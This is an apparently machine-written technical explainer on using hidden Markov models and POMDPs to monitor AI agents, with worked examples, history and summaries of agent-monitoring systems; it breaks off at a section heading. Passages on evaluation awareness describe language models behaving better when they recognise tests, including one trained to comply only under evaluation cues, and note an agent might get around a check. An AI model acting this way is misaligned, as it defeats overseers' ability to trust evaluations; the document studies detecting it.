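# Hidden Markov models and POMDPs for detecting when an agent's hidden state diverges from expectation

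## What the models are and where they came from

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a statistical model of a system that moves step by step between hidden states and produces a visible output at each step. One state can produce different outputs, and different states can produce the same one, so an observer can only estimate how probable each state is. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds choices and a penalty for each, so the observer can also work out what to do when the state is uncertain. Mathematicians and control engineers developed both models in the 1960s and 1970s. Engineers and scientists have since applied them to speech recognition, decoding noisy signals, gene finding and machine maintenance.

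Here, the models are used to supervise an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. Such programs are now usually built around a large language model. The operator wants to know whether the agent is still working reliably but can't observe this directly, and has only a log of passed and failed checks, retries and tool calls. Both reliable and unreliable agents pass some checks and fail others, so a single failure is weak evidence of a problem. Several failures close together are stronger evidence, and an HMM gives a way to calculate how much stronger.

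### From the Markov chain to the hidden Markov model

A Markov chain is a random sequence of states $X_1, X_2, \dots$ in which the next state depends on the past only through the present state. If there are $N$ possible states, a table of $N \times N$ transition probabilities describes how the chain moves:

$$a_{ij} = P(X_{t+1} = j \mid X_t = i)$$

These probabilities are the same at every step, and each row of the table sums to 1. Starting the chain also requires the initial probabilities $\pi_i = P(X_1 = i)$.

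Suppose an agent is either reliable (R) or unreliable (U) at each step. From one step to the next, a reliable agent becomes unreliable with probability 0.05, and an unreliable one recovers with probability 0.10. These numbers are illustrative. A reliable spell lasts 1/0.05 = 20 steps on average, and an unreliable spell lasts 1/0.10 = 10. If the agent is certainly reliable just before step 1, the probability of U is 0.05 at step 1 and 0.0925 at step 2, and it climbs towards one third, the long-run share of steps the agent spends in U.

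In a hidden Markov model the chain runs out of sight. What the observer gets at each step is an observation $Y_t$, which the current state produces with an emission probability:

$$b_j(k) = P(Y_t = k \mid X_t = j)$$

In this example, the observation is the result of a check on the agent's latest step. The check fails with probability 0.1 when the agent is reliable and 0.6 when it is unreliable.

| | Reliable (R) | Unreliable (U) |
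|---|---|---|
| Probability before the first check | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Next state is R | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Next state is U | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Check passes | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Check fails | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The 0.05 in the first row is the predicted belief in U, which is the probability of U at the next step before that step's observation is known. The sequence of observations to explain is pass, fail, fail, fail.

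An HMM rests on two independence assumptions. The next hidden state depends only on the current hidden state, and not on how long the agent has been in it or on anything observed so far. The current observation depends only on the current hidden state, and not on earlier states or earlier observations. Ephraim and Merhav (2002), in *Hidden Markov Processes*, a long survey of the theory, put this in the language of communications engineering: an HMM is a Markov chain seen through a memoryless channel, that is, a noisy line that distorts each symbol afresh. Together the two assumptions let one write the probability of any hidden path $x_1, \dots, x_T$ along with the observations $y_1, \dots, y_T$ as a plain product:

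$$P(x_{1:T}, y_{1:T}) = \pi_{x_1} b_{x_1}(y_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} a_{x_{t-1} x_t}\, b_{x_t}(y_t)$$

For the observed run, the path on which the agent is reliable at the first step and unreliable at the other three has a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.0075. The path on which the agent stays reliable throughout and is unlucky three times has a probability of about 0.0007. A breakdown after the first step is thus about ten times as probable as three instances of bad luck, although the model gives a breakdown a probability of only 0.05 at any given step. A proper answer also has to weigh the other fourteen paths.

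Under the assumption about observations, the checks are independent of one another only once the hidden states are fixed. To someone who does not know the states, each result gives information about the next, and the method relies on this dependence. In the example, the second check fails with probability 0.146 if the first result is unknown and 0.227 if the first check failed.

Real agents often don't fit either assumption well. An agent that fails a check often retries the same step, and the retry may fail for the same outside reason, such as a missing file, whatever state the agent is in. The model would then count one outside problem as two separate signs that the agent is unreliable. The chance of a breakdown may also differ between step 3 and step 300. The hidden state "unreliable" is a statistical construct, a label for a row of numbers in the model, and it need not correspond to any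 part of the agent.

### Adding actions and rewards

A POMDP adds a set of actions to an HMM. The action $a$ may affect both how the hidden state changes and what the observer sees. The transition probability becomes $P(s' \mid s, a)$, for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, and the emission probability becomes $P(o \mid s', a)$, where $o$ is the observation that follows. A reward $r(s, a)$, which can be negative, measures how good each action is in each state. The specification also needs a starting belief and either a fixed number of steps or a discount factor, a number below 1 that gives each later reward less weight. Solving a POMDP means finding a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every belief, that maximizes the expected total reward.

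In the supervision problem, the operator might let the agent continue, have a person inspect its work, or restart it. Restarting changes the agent's hidden state. Inspection is useful only because it makes the operator's belief about that state more precise. The rewards penalize using the reviewer's time, abandoning a healthy run, and letting a broken one continue.

A POMDP with a single action and no rewards is an HMM. If each observation reveals the state, the POMDP is an ordinary Markov decision process, and its policy can use the state directly instead of a belief.

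The word "agent" can be confusing because, in work on POMDPs, it means whoever makes the decisions. When a POMDP is used to supervise an AI agent, the decision-maker is the operator or a monitoring program, and the AI agent is the system whose state is hidden.

### The Princeton work on hidden Markov models

Models with a hidden Markov chain predate the name "hidden Markov model". Ephraim and Merhav recount that Claude Shannon modeled information sources as deterministic functions of Markov chains in 1948. In such a model each state always emits the same symbol, but several states may share a symbol, so the observer cannot always tell them apart. Requiring one symbol per state is less restrictive than it looks. The running example fits this form if the chain has four states (R with a pass, R with a fail, U with a pass, U with a fail) and the observer sees only the pass or fail.

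The harder problem was estimating the transition and emission probabilities from data. The solution came from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in Princeton, where some of the mathematics was classified. *A conversation with John (jack) Ferguson about Lloyd Welch* (2023) recounts the beginnings as remembered by Jack Ferguson, who joined IDA's Communications Research Division in June 1962. In 1963 his colleague Lloyd Welch devised an iterative procedure that starts from a guess at the parameters and repeatedly improves it, and he had a heuristic argument for why it should work. Leonard Baum formulated the procedure mathematically and wanted a proof. He had a programmer try the idea on many polynomials, and their values rose every time. He then offered the problem to visiting mathematicians for a summer or two until Jack Eagon found the proof.

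The open literature on hidden Markov models (HMMs) begins with Baum and Petrie's *Statistical Inference for Probabilistic Functions of Finite State Markov Chains* (1966). Ephraim and Merhav credit that paper with introducing the model in full generality, and Baum and Petrie's work from 1966 to 1969 with the basic statistical theory for finitely many states and possible observations. Baum and Petrie proved that, under suitable conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimate (the parameter values that make the observed data most probable) approaches the true values as the data grow, and that the distribution of its errors approaches a bell curve. They also proved a limit theorem that bears directly on detection. When one of two HMMs generates the data, the log-likelihood ratio between them (the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they give to the observations), divided by the number of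 steps, converges to a constant. If the constant is not zero, evidence for the right model accumulates at a steady average rate, however noisy the individual observations are.

Eagon's proof appeared the following year in a four-page note, Baum and Eagon (1967), *An Inequality with Applications to Statistical Estimation for Probabilistic Functions*. It contains a general theorem about polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. The probability of an observed sequence is such a polynomial in the model's parameters, so no round of re-estimation can lower the likelihood. The note also applies the inequality to G. R. Blakley's model of natural selection, where it implies that a population's adaptation never decreases from one generation to the next.

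Ted Petrie's 1969 paper dealt with identifiability, the question of whether two different sets of parameters can give every observed sequence the same probability. Baum and Eagon had already cited his answer, from an internal IDA paper, that "in general" they cannot, apart from relabellings of the states. This exception matters when building a detector. Swapping the two columns of the running example, along with their transition probabilities, leaves the probability of every possible run of passes and failures unchanged. The data can establish that there are two conditions, one with many failures and one with few, but the person reading the fitted table has to judge whether to call the condition with many failures "unreliable".

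In 1970 Baum, Petrie, George Soules and Norman Weiss extended the work to observations of any kind, including continuous measurements. According to Ephraim and Merhav, the four researchers gave recursions for the probability of each hidden state given the whole observed sequence, the general form of the estimation procedure, and a proof that it converges locally. The procedure, commonly called the Baum–Welch algorithm, is an instance of the expectation–maximization algorithm that Dempster, Laird and Rubin published in 1977.

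Welch's name is on none of these papers. According to Ferguson, Welch and Baum never wrote a joint unclassified paper, and everything the division published had to pass government censors, so the published record doesn't reliably show who had which idea or when. Ferguson's account is first-hand, but he gave it sixty years later and it contains some small errors (he places the 1970 paper in 1968). It is still consistent with the other evidence. The first reference in the 1967 note is an internal working paper by Baum on a statistical estimation procedure, and Welch (2003) devoted his Shannon Lecture, the talk that accompanies information theory's main award, to the algorithm and the ideas that led to it.

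The new part of the Princeton work seems to be the estimation of unknown parameters. Others had already worked out how to calculate hidden-state probabilities when the parameters are known. Ferguson says that the Russian engineer Ruslan Stratonovich had described both the forward and backward parts of that calculation, under the name "conditional Markov processes", and that Welch had never seen the paper. Ephraim and Merhav point to similar recursions in earlier work by Chang and Hancock on communication channels in which successive symbols interfere with one another.

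The term "hidden Markov model" hardly appears in the literature of the 1960s, because Baum and his colleagues wrote of probabilistic functions of Markov chains. Ferguson credits the modern term to Lee Neuwirth, another IDA mathematician, while Ephraim and Merhav think it probably first appeared in a volume that Ferguson edited in 1980. They may both be right, if people at the institute used the term before anyone printed it. The volume came out of lectures for invited outsiders, which Rabiner, in *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model*, describes as the breakthrough in making the method popular. Until then, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM had been nearly the only ones using it for speech. In 2002, Ephraim and Merhav listed fault detection among the newer applications, and it is the one closest to monitoring an agent.

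### The control engineers

Work on decisions under a hidden state began at least as early as work on hidden Markov models. Karl Johan Åström, a Swedish control theorist then at IBM's Nordic Laboratory, published *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information* (1964) as a laboratory technical paper. The journal version, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), came out a year before Baum and Petrie's first paper. A second part, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete Stateinformation II* (1968), is a Lund Institute of Technology report on the convexity of the loss function.

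The better-known papers came later, from operations research. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, considered a controller that cannot see a system's internal state and has only outputs that are "probabilistically related" to it. Their worked example is machine maintenance, a problem similar to supervising an agent. They proved that with a finite number of decisions left, the best achievable payoff is a piecewise linear, convex function of the state probabilities, and they outlined an algorithm that uses this shape. Sondik (1978), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, treated problems that have no fixed end and discount later costs. In that paper, the probability distribution over the hidden states is the object to be controlled. With two states, the distribution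 reduces to a single number between 0 and 1, the belief in U.

The POMDP problem dates from 1965, and the first results on convexity came about five years before the 1973 paper, judging by the title of Åström's second part. POMDPs are commonly dated from the 1973 paper, which is a fair date for a practical way of solving them.

Smallwood and Sondik studied how to choose actions when the transition and emission probabilities are already known. Baum and his colleagues studied how to estimate those probabilities in a setting with no actions to choose. Someone who supervises an agent has to do both, and also has to detect when the model generating the data changes. Neither group addressed that problem, because both assumed that a single fixed model generates all the data.

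### Three meanings of "diverges from expectation"

An operator who says that an agent has diverged from expectation may mean that it is probably in a known bad state. In that case, the model includes a state such as U, with its own failure rate, and an alarm goes off when the belief in U, given the observations so far, passes a threshold. Someone has to describe the bad state in advance, using either labelled failures or a fitted model whose states have been interpreted.

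The operator may instead mean that the agent's run is improbable under the reference model, which is fitted to runs that people have accepted as normal. The test then uses the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the whole observed sequence, summed over all hidden paths. The operator has to compare it with the likelihoods of ordinary runs of the same length, because any exact sequence of a hundred checks has a tiny probability. The test requires no description of the failure, so it can detect problems that nobody foresaw, but it gives little hint of what the problem is.

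The process that generates the behaviour may instead have changed. For example, a vendor may replace the language model underneath the agent, or the tasks may get harder, so that the transition or emission probabilities differ from some unknown step onwards. A detector can track this by accumulating the log-likelihood ratio between the old and new parameters at each step. It is difficult to raise the alarm soon after a change without also raising it often when there has been none.

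Either of these can occur without the other. In a long log from the running example, about one in sixteen stretches of three consecutive checks would be all failures. An agent in such a stretch is very likely in U, and an operator may well want to step in, but such stretches are routine under the model. If an agent instead passes a hundred checks without a failure, the belief in R is about 96 percent, so a detector that watches only for U would not raise an alarm. But the expected number of failures in a hundred checks is about 26, and the probability of none is roughly one in four million. The agent may be much better than the model predicts, the check may have stopped working, or the agent may have found a way around it.

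Both of these tests can miss a change in the process for a while. If the probability of moving from R to U rises from 0.05 to 0.20 and nothing else changes, the long-run share of steps in U doubles from one third to two thirds, and the failure rate rises from 27 to 43 percent. Four checks are too few to distinguish these rates. Each unreliable spell looks the same as before, so only the frequency of the spells reveals the change.

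The distinction between a change of state and a change of process depends partly on how the model is built. If U had no path back to R, entering U would be a permanent change at an unknown time, and the belief in U would be the probability that the change has already occurred. The modeler's choice of hidden states therefore also determines which departures the model treats as normal behavior for the agent.

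## Choosing what to observe and which hidden states to assume

At each step, the running example records only whether a check passed. A real log also contains the names of the tools the agent called, error codes, the text of messages and sometimes a score from a grading program. Before fitting an HMM, the modeler has to choose which of these to keep and turn each step into one symbol from a fixed list, called the alphabet.

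### From a log to a sequence of symbols

Suppose an agent is repairing a program that reads a file of prices. The agent's log has four steps, and the table shows three ways to code them.

| Step | Log entry | Result only | Result and cause | Tool, result, cause and retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the program; check passes | pass | pass | read, pass |
| 2 | Edits the program; one test fails | fail | test failure | edit, test failure |
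| 3 | Edits it again; the same test fails | fail | test failure | edit, test failure, retry |
| 4 | Runs the program; price file not found | fail | missing file | run, missing file |

The coarsest coding gives the sequence from the running example: pass, fail, fail, fail. It treats all failures alike, although some may have nothing to do with the agent. Suppose a file is missing with probability 0.05 whether the agent is reliable or not. The overall failure rates are 0.1 in R and 0.6 in U, so the probability of a test failure must be 0.05 in R and 0.55 in U. A test failure is then 11 times as probable in U as in R, while a missing file is equally probable in both. The coarse coding uses a ratio of 6 for both kinds of failure.

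If the agent stays in one state from step 2 to step 4, the coarse coding makes the three failures 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as probable in U as in R. With causes included, the ratio is 11 × 11 × 1 = 121. If all three failures had been missing files, the coarse coding would still give 216, although the failures would be no evidence about the agent's state.

Finer codings need more data. An HMM with $N$ states and $M$ symbols has $N(M-1)$ free emission probabilities. With two states, that is 2 for the coarsest coding and 4 for the one with causes. For an agent with 20 tools, five kinds of result and a retry flag, there are 200 possible symbols and 398 free emission probabilities, but thirty runs of ten steps provide only 300 observations. Many symbols will never occur in those runs. If the fitted model gives them zero probability, it will also give zero probability to any later run that contains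 one, even an ordinary run. Adding a small constant to every count prevents this, but it adds no information about how likely those symbols are. It is usually better to start with few symbols and split one only when its parts seem to differ between the conditions of interest and each part occurs often enough to estimate.

Free text needs the most simplification. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a customer support agent whose conversations pass through simple rules. Customers say they are abroad in many ways, and the rules record only that they are abroad. Different conversations then map to the same few states, so the counts for each state build up. But the data omits anything without a rule, such as a customer's growing irritation.

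A modeler can sort a continuous score, such as a grade between 0 and 1, into bands or leave it continuous. With a cut at 0.5, grades of 0.02 and 0.49 become the same symbol, while 0.49 and 0.51 become different ones. Leaving the score continuous means giving each hidden state a probability density over scores, often a bell curve with its own mean and spread. This keeps the exact score but requires assuming a shape for the density, and a bell curve fits badly if the grader gives mostly zeros and ones.

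### When the log already records the condition

Sometimes no hidden state is needed. If the log shows the condition that the operator cares about, an ordinary Markov chain will do, and its transition probabilities come from counting:

$$\hat a_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times state $j$ followed state $i$. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) applies this to conversations with language models, labelling a given behavior as present or absent at each turn. If the previous turn made no difference, the two probabilities of staying in the same state would add up to 1. For the open models tested, the sum was generally above 1, so the behavior tended to persist.

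A fitted chain can also forecast future states. If a log recorded R and U directly, the running example's numbers would give a reliable agent a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, chance of becoming unreliable within the next five steps. Three recent systems for monitoring agents make such forecasts.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as a list of true-or-false statements about the agent and its surroundings. For a household agent, these might be that the stove is on, that the agent is in the kitchen, and that it has been away for longer than a set limit. The monitor estimates the probability that the run will stay safe from its current state onwards and intervenes when this falls below a threshold. For each simulated household task, the monitor's Markov chain came from 30 runs of an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.63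 percent of cases and completed 59.38 percent of tasks. At a threshold of 0.9, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.07 percent of cases and task completion to 47.74 percent. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.60 percent and task completion to 10.42 percent.

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on a driving simulator, whose controller is not a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios. At 0.5, the false alarm rate was 75 percent. The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive at that setting, so the early warning has little value.

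The length of a step also matters. In the driving data, a step lasts a tenth of a second and the chain stays in the same state with a probability above 99.9 percent, so changes of state are very rare in the counts. The household chains don't have this problem, but 30 runs is still far below the 530 to 100,000 that Wang and colleagues calculate for their strongest guarantee of accuracy. That guarantee would also cover only sampling error, so more runs won't correct the forecast if the true-or-false statements leave out something that affects what happens next.

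*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) defines 60 states by combining the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels) and how far its actions can be undone (three levels). The data are 357 runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet, covering 40 tasks in a simulated environment. The 285 runs used for fitting contain 2,375 transitions, while a transition table for 60 states has 3,600 cells. Many of those cells are impossible because the first two levels can never go down, but the rest would still have few observations each. The fitted chain therefore uses five risk levels: SAFE, MILD, ELEVATED, CRITICAL and VIOLATED. Accuracy in predicting the next state rose from 65.6 percent with 35 runs to 72.3 percent with 178, then leveled off at about 74 percent.

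The monitor uses the probability of reaching VIOLATED within a few steps, with a separate chain for each of four task categories. On 72 test runs, it flagged 94.7 percent of the runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps beforehand, and 11.8 percent of the safe ones. A language model judging each step separately flagged 52.6 percent of the runs that ended in a violation and 38.2 percent of the safe ones.

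But the task category alone predicts violations about as well as the monitor does. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 on data handling, compared with 6 of the 157 on system administration and debugging. A rule that flags every research, communication and data-handling run before the agent has done anything would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). These figures cover all the runs, not just the test set, but they leave little evidence that tracking the agent's state adds anything to knowing its task.

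Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent in their experiments would eventually violate safety if nobody supervised it. This follows from their chain's design, in which VIOLATED is the only state the chain cannot leave and no state represents finishing the task.

The chain in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) has two final states, success and failure. Its method, TraceToChain, describes each step by features such as the type of tool, a retry flag and an error code, and then groups similar steps automatically into states such as planning, calling a tool or retrying. The quantity it predicts is the probability of success within $d$ steps:

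$$R(d) = \sum_{t=0}^{d-1} e^{\top} Q^{t} r$$

The matrix $Q$ holds the transition probabilities among the non-final states, the vector $r$ holds each state's probability of moving directly to success, and $e$ selects the starting state. Each term is the probability of spending exactly $t$ steps in non-final states and then succeeding. The method was tested on seven simulated agent frameworks, each with 200 runs for fitting and 200 for testing. The predicted success curve was never more than 0.053 from the observed one. Because the simulated runs came from a Markov chain with added noise, the test shows that the method can recover a chain where there is one, but gives little evidence about whether real agents behave like one.

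The two checks of fit in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* may be more useful than that result for choosing a model. The first compares predicted and observed times to success. The second tests whether a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two, describes the data better than a first-order chain. The second check rejected the first-order chain on all 15 data sets that came from a second-order chain, while the first check rejected it on none. When the first-order chain fails, the paper suggests trying new features, separating the data into groups, or using a richer model such as an HMM.

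These systems work directly from the log because it records what they need, such as whether the stove is on or whether the agent has opened a confidential file. When the log records this, a Markov chain is better than an HMM because its parameters come from counts and every state has a known meaning, so nobody has to guess which fitted state is the bad one.

A chain of this kind cannot work if the log doesn't record the condition. No entry shows that an agent has misunderstood its task, and a chain built on passes and failures has no state for it. Such a chain also forecasts poorly, because it gives the same forecast after every failure. In the running example, the HMM gives the next check a 26 percent chance of failing after a pass and then one failure, but 52 percent after a pass and then three failures. A chain with a longer memory could come closer to the HMM's forecasts, but each extra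 step of memory doubles the number of histories to count, and the chain still wouldn't give the probability that the agent is unreliable.

### Allowing for the task

A dependence on older results is not proof that the agent's condition has changed. Hard tasks often come in groups, and they produce groups of failures too. Suppose one task in five is hard and the check fails with these probabilities:

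| | Reliable (R) | Unreliable (U) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Hard task | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Averaged over tasks, the failure rates are still 0.1 and 0.6. But a reliable agent working through a series of hard tasks fails 30 percent of its checks, three times the rate in a model that omits task difficulty. Three failures on hard tasks are only about 19 times as probable in U as in R, compared with 216 times in that model. Omitting difficulty can do more harm if the modeler estimates the HMM from such data, because the state with many failures may represent hard tasks. An operator who labels that state "unreliable" will then interrupt agents that are working normally.

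The remedy is to supply the task type as an input $u_t$ and let the emission probabilities depend on it:

$$b_j(k \mid u) = P(Y_t = k \mid X_t = j,\ u_t = u)$$

*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) uses this form, with a separate probability of success for each combination of hidden state and task subdomain. This again leaves little data for some combinations, so the model assumes that the success probabilities are related, and estimates for rare combinations draw partly on data from common ones.

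Task type can distort the transitions as well. When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all their tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 46.3 percent for an agent at the MILD level but only 29.5 percent for one at the CRITICAL level. This was partly because MILD occurred disproportionately in research and communication runs, all of which ended in a violation. Within each task category, violations were more likely at higher risk levels.

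A model can therefore let both sets of probabilities depend on the input. Bengio and Frasconi (1994), in *An Input Output HMM Architecture*, introduced such a model and a way to train it with the expectation–maximization algorithm. Bengio and Frasconi called it an input–output HMM, because it relates a sequence of inputs to a sequence of outputs. Given the inputs, the probability of a hidden path and its observations is

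$$P(x_{1:T}, y_{1:T} \mid u_{1:T}) = \pi_{x_1} b_{x_1}(y_1 \mid u_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} a_{x_{t-1}x_t}(u_t)\, b_{x_t}(y_t \mid u_t)$$

This is the earlier product with $u_t$ added. The model can separate the task's effects from the agent's only if the inputs don't depend on how the agent is doing. If someone labels a task "hard" because the agent failed it, the model will treat failures that the agent caused as effects of the task. The agent also chooses its own tools, so an odd choice may be a symptom of trouble. In that case, the tool name should be an observation instead of an input.

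The choice of observations and inputs affects whose hidden state the model describes. In *How Candidly Built State-Aware Agent Harnesses with LangSmith*, Levine and Hendershott (2026) describe an input–output HMM for conversations with their company's financial assistant. The observations are the user's behavior, such as message length, and the inputs that affect the transitions are the assistant's behavior, such as whether it keeps to the topic. The hidden state therefore describes the user. To monitor the assistant, the model would need the user's requests as inputs and the assistant's behavior as observations. Levine and Hendershott chose four states partly because that number fitted new data best (a later section covers this choice). About 78 percent of conversations reached a resolution in the most engaged state, compared with about 30 percent in the disengaging one. They say that a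 policy based on the model reduces the share of user turns in the disengaging state from 23 to 11 percent. They add that only a randomized experiment can show whether the assistant's responses cause such shifts, and they report no results from one.

### What a hidden state may be taken to mean

A fitted state is only a statistical construct, so claiming that it reflects something inside the agent requires further evidence. Evaluation awareness, a language model's recognition that it is being tested, is a good example because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in normal use.

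One proposal treats a model's awareness of being tested as a hidden state. The inputs are cues in the prompt that suggest a test, and the observations are features of the responses, such as how often the model refuses a request. The aim is to find out whether good behavior depends on awareness. This is possible only if the cues change the model's awareness and its behavior differs between the aware and unaware states. The cues must also leave the task unchanged, since otherwise the new wording could explain any change in behavior.

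Even then, the evidence shrinks quickly as awareness improves. Suppose a language model recognizes a test with probability $e$, and that it breaks a rule at rate $p$ when it does and at a higher rate $q$ when it does not. During tests, the overall rate exceeds $p$ by

$$(1-e)(q-p)$$

Unless $p$ is close to zero, the number of responses needed to detect this excess is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the excess. Raising $e$ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the excess to a fifth, which requires about 25 times as many responses. If the model always recognizes the test, the excess can't be detected with any number of responses.

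*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes the general argument that if an agent can respond to signs of being tested, a finite set of behavioral tests can only narrow the possibilities to a group of agents that all behave the same way under those tests, some of which may behave differently elsewhere. To show that such an agent can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply when the prompt openly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when an equivalent prompt did not. The inability to separate these agents by testing is the identifiability problem again, but relabelling the states doesn't solve it because the agents really are different.

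Measurements from inside a language model can add evidence, but they don't establish what a state means either. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction in the internal activations of six open-weight models that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. In every model, the best layer scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But the signal correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with a judge's ratings of how much awareness of a test each response showed. Pushing the activations towards the "test" side raised those ratings in most of the models tried, so the direction has some connection to what the models write.

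There are two reasons to be cautious about the low correlation. At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses received the lowest rating, which left little variation in the ratings to correlate with. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary prompts from real conversations, so the direction may partly reflect differences in style. Still, a hidden state fitted to a model's words could easily differ from one fitted to its activations, even if both were labeled "evaluation awareness".

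Checking such a label requires a record of the condition that is separate from the observations used to fit the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tries to create one by building a language model that emits an otherwise meaningless marker whenever it recognizes a test but never mentions the test in words. A researcher could fit an HMM to the rest of the output and check whether the inferred state matches the marker. For an ordinary agent, the nearest equivalent is a set of runs in which people judged at each step whether the agent was still working reliably.

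## Computing the probability of each hidden state

Suppose the modeler has chosen two hidden states and a pass-or-fail alphabet, and already knows the parameters. (The next section explains how to estimate them from past runs.) The operator wants the belief in U after every check, while the agent is still working. One way to compute it is to add up the probabilities of all the hidden paths that end in U and divide by the total for all paths. This is manageable in the running example, where four checks give sixteen paths. But $N$ states and $T$ checks give $N^T$ paths, which is about $10^{30}$ for two states and a hundred checks.

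The forward algorithm gets the same answer without listing any paths. Because of the Markov assumption, paths that arrive at the same state can share one running total.

### Predict, then correct

Let $q_{t-1}(i)$ be the belief in state $i$ after the first $t-1$ observations. The first move carries this belief through the transition probabilities to give the predicted belief:

$$p_t(j) = \sum_i q_{t-1}(i)\, a_{ij}$$

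At the first step there is no earlier belief, and $p_1(j)$ is the initial probability $\pi_j$.

The second move takes account of the new observation $y_t$. By Bayes' rule, each state's predicted belief is multiplied by the probability that this state produces $y_t$, and the results are then rescaled to sum to 1:

$$q_t(j) = \frac{b_j(y_t)\, p_t(j)}{c_t}, \qquad c_t = \sum_j b_j(y_t)\, p_t(j)$$

Prediction relies on the model's assumption about transitions, and correction on its assumption about observations. Engineers call the repeated calculation filtering.

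In the running example, the belief in U is 0.023 after the first check passes. The predicted belief for the second check is 0.977 × 0.05 + 0.023 × 0.90 = 0.069, since the agent may have just broken down or may have been unreliable already. The second check fails, which had a probability of 0.931 × 0.1 + 0.069 × 0.6 = 0.135. U contributes 0.042 of that, so the new belief is 0.042/0.135, or 0.309. The table gives the whole run.

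| Step | Result | Predicted belief in U | Normalizing constant $c_t$ | Belief in U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.050 | 0.875 | 0.023 |
| 2 | fail | 0.069 | 0.135 | 0.309 |
| 3 | fail | 0.313 | 0.256 | 0.732 |
| 4 | fail | 0.672 | 0.436 | 0.925 |

After one failure, the agent is still probably reliable, because reliable agents are much more common at that point and even they fail a tenth of their checks.

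With two states, the correction is simpler in terms of odds, the belief in U divided by the belief in R. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and a pass multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) uses the logarithm of this form to monitor language models as they reason through mathematics problems. On the log scale, a failure adds 1.79 and a pass subtracts 0.81, so it takes a little over two passes to cancel one failure. If the agent could never change state, these terms would add up, and the belief in U in the example would be 0.835 after the fourth check. It is 0.925 because the model allows for a breakdown after step 1, in which case the early pass is no evidence against U.

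### The likelihood and the cost

The normalizing constant $c_t$ is the probability of the new observation given all the earlier ones. Multiplying these conditional probabilities together gives the likelihood of the run:

$$P(y_{1:T}) = c_1 c_2 \cdots c_T$$

In the example, 0.875 × 0.135 × 0.256 × 0.436 is about 0.0132, which is also the sum over all sixteen paths. The filter therefore produces the likelihood without extra computation, and a later section uses it to judge whether a finished run is too improbable.

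Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Hidden Markov Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, that the work for a run of $T$ checks is proportional to $N^2T$, because each prediction combines $N$ old states with $N$ new ones. Two states and a hundred checks require about 400 products. Doubling the length of the run doubles the work but squares the number of paths.

Textbooks often write the forward algorithm without the rescaling. It then tracks the joint probability of the observations so far and the current state:

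$$\alpha_t(j) = P(y_{1:t}, X_t = j) = b_j(y_t) \sum_i \alpha_{t-1}(i)\, a_{ij}$$

This is the belief $q_t(j)$ multiplied by $c_1 \cdots c_t$. It is mathematically correct but fails on a computer on long runs, because the values keep shrinking. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot hold a positive number below about $5 \times 10^{-324}$ and rounds anything much smaller to zero. With the running example's parameters, the values typically reach zero after 1,300 to 1,500 checks. With a large alphabet in which a typical observation has a probability of 0.01, they reach zero after only about 160 steps. Every state then has the value zero, so computing the belief means dividing zero by zero.

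Rescaling at every step solves the problem because the beliefs then always sum to 1. The program keeps the likelihood as a sum of logarithms, which for the example is −0.134 − 2.005 − 1.361 − 0.830 = −4.33. Rahimi warns in *An Erratum for "A Tutorial on Hidden Markov Models"* that the scaling section of Lawrence Rabiner's widely used 1989 tutorial contains subtle errors that can lead to flawed programs.

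A single correction can also underflow if an observation is extremely improbable in every state. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which describes a language-model agent that plans with a belief about its surroundings, handles this by adding the logarithms of the predicted belief and the emission probability for each state, subtracting the largest sum from each, then converting back from logarithms and rescaling. The subtraction doesn't change the final belief because the rescaling cancels it.

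If an observation has a probability of exactly zero in every state, Bayes' rule gives no answer. The program in *Belief-State Engine* logs the event and continues from a belief fixed in advance. The filter that Song and colleagues built keeps the predicted belief, as if the step had provided no evidence. That is a reasonable way to keep the filter running, but a monitor should also log the event. An observation that is impossible under the reference model may be the clearest sign of trouble in the run, and the belief in U will not reflect it.

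### An alarm on the belief

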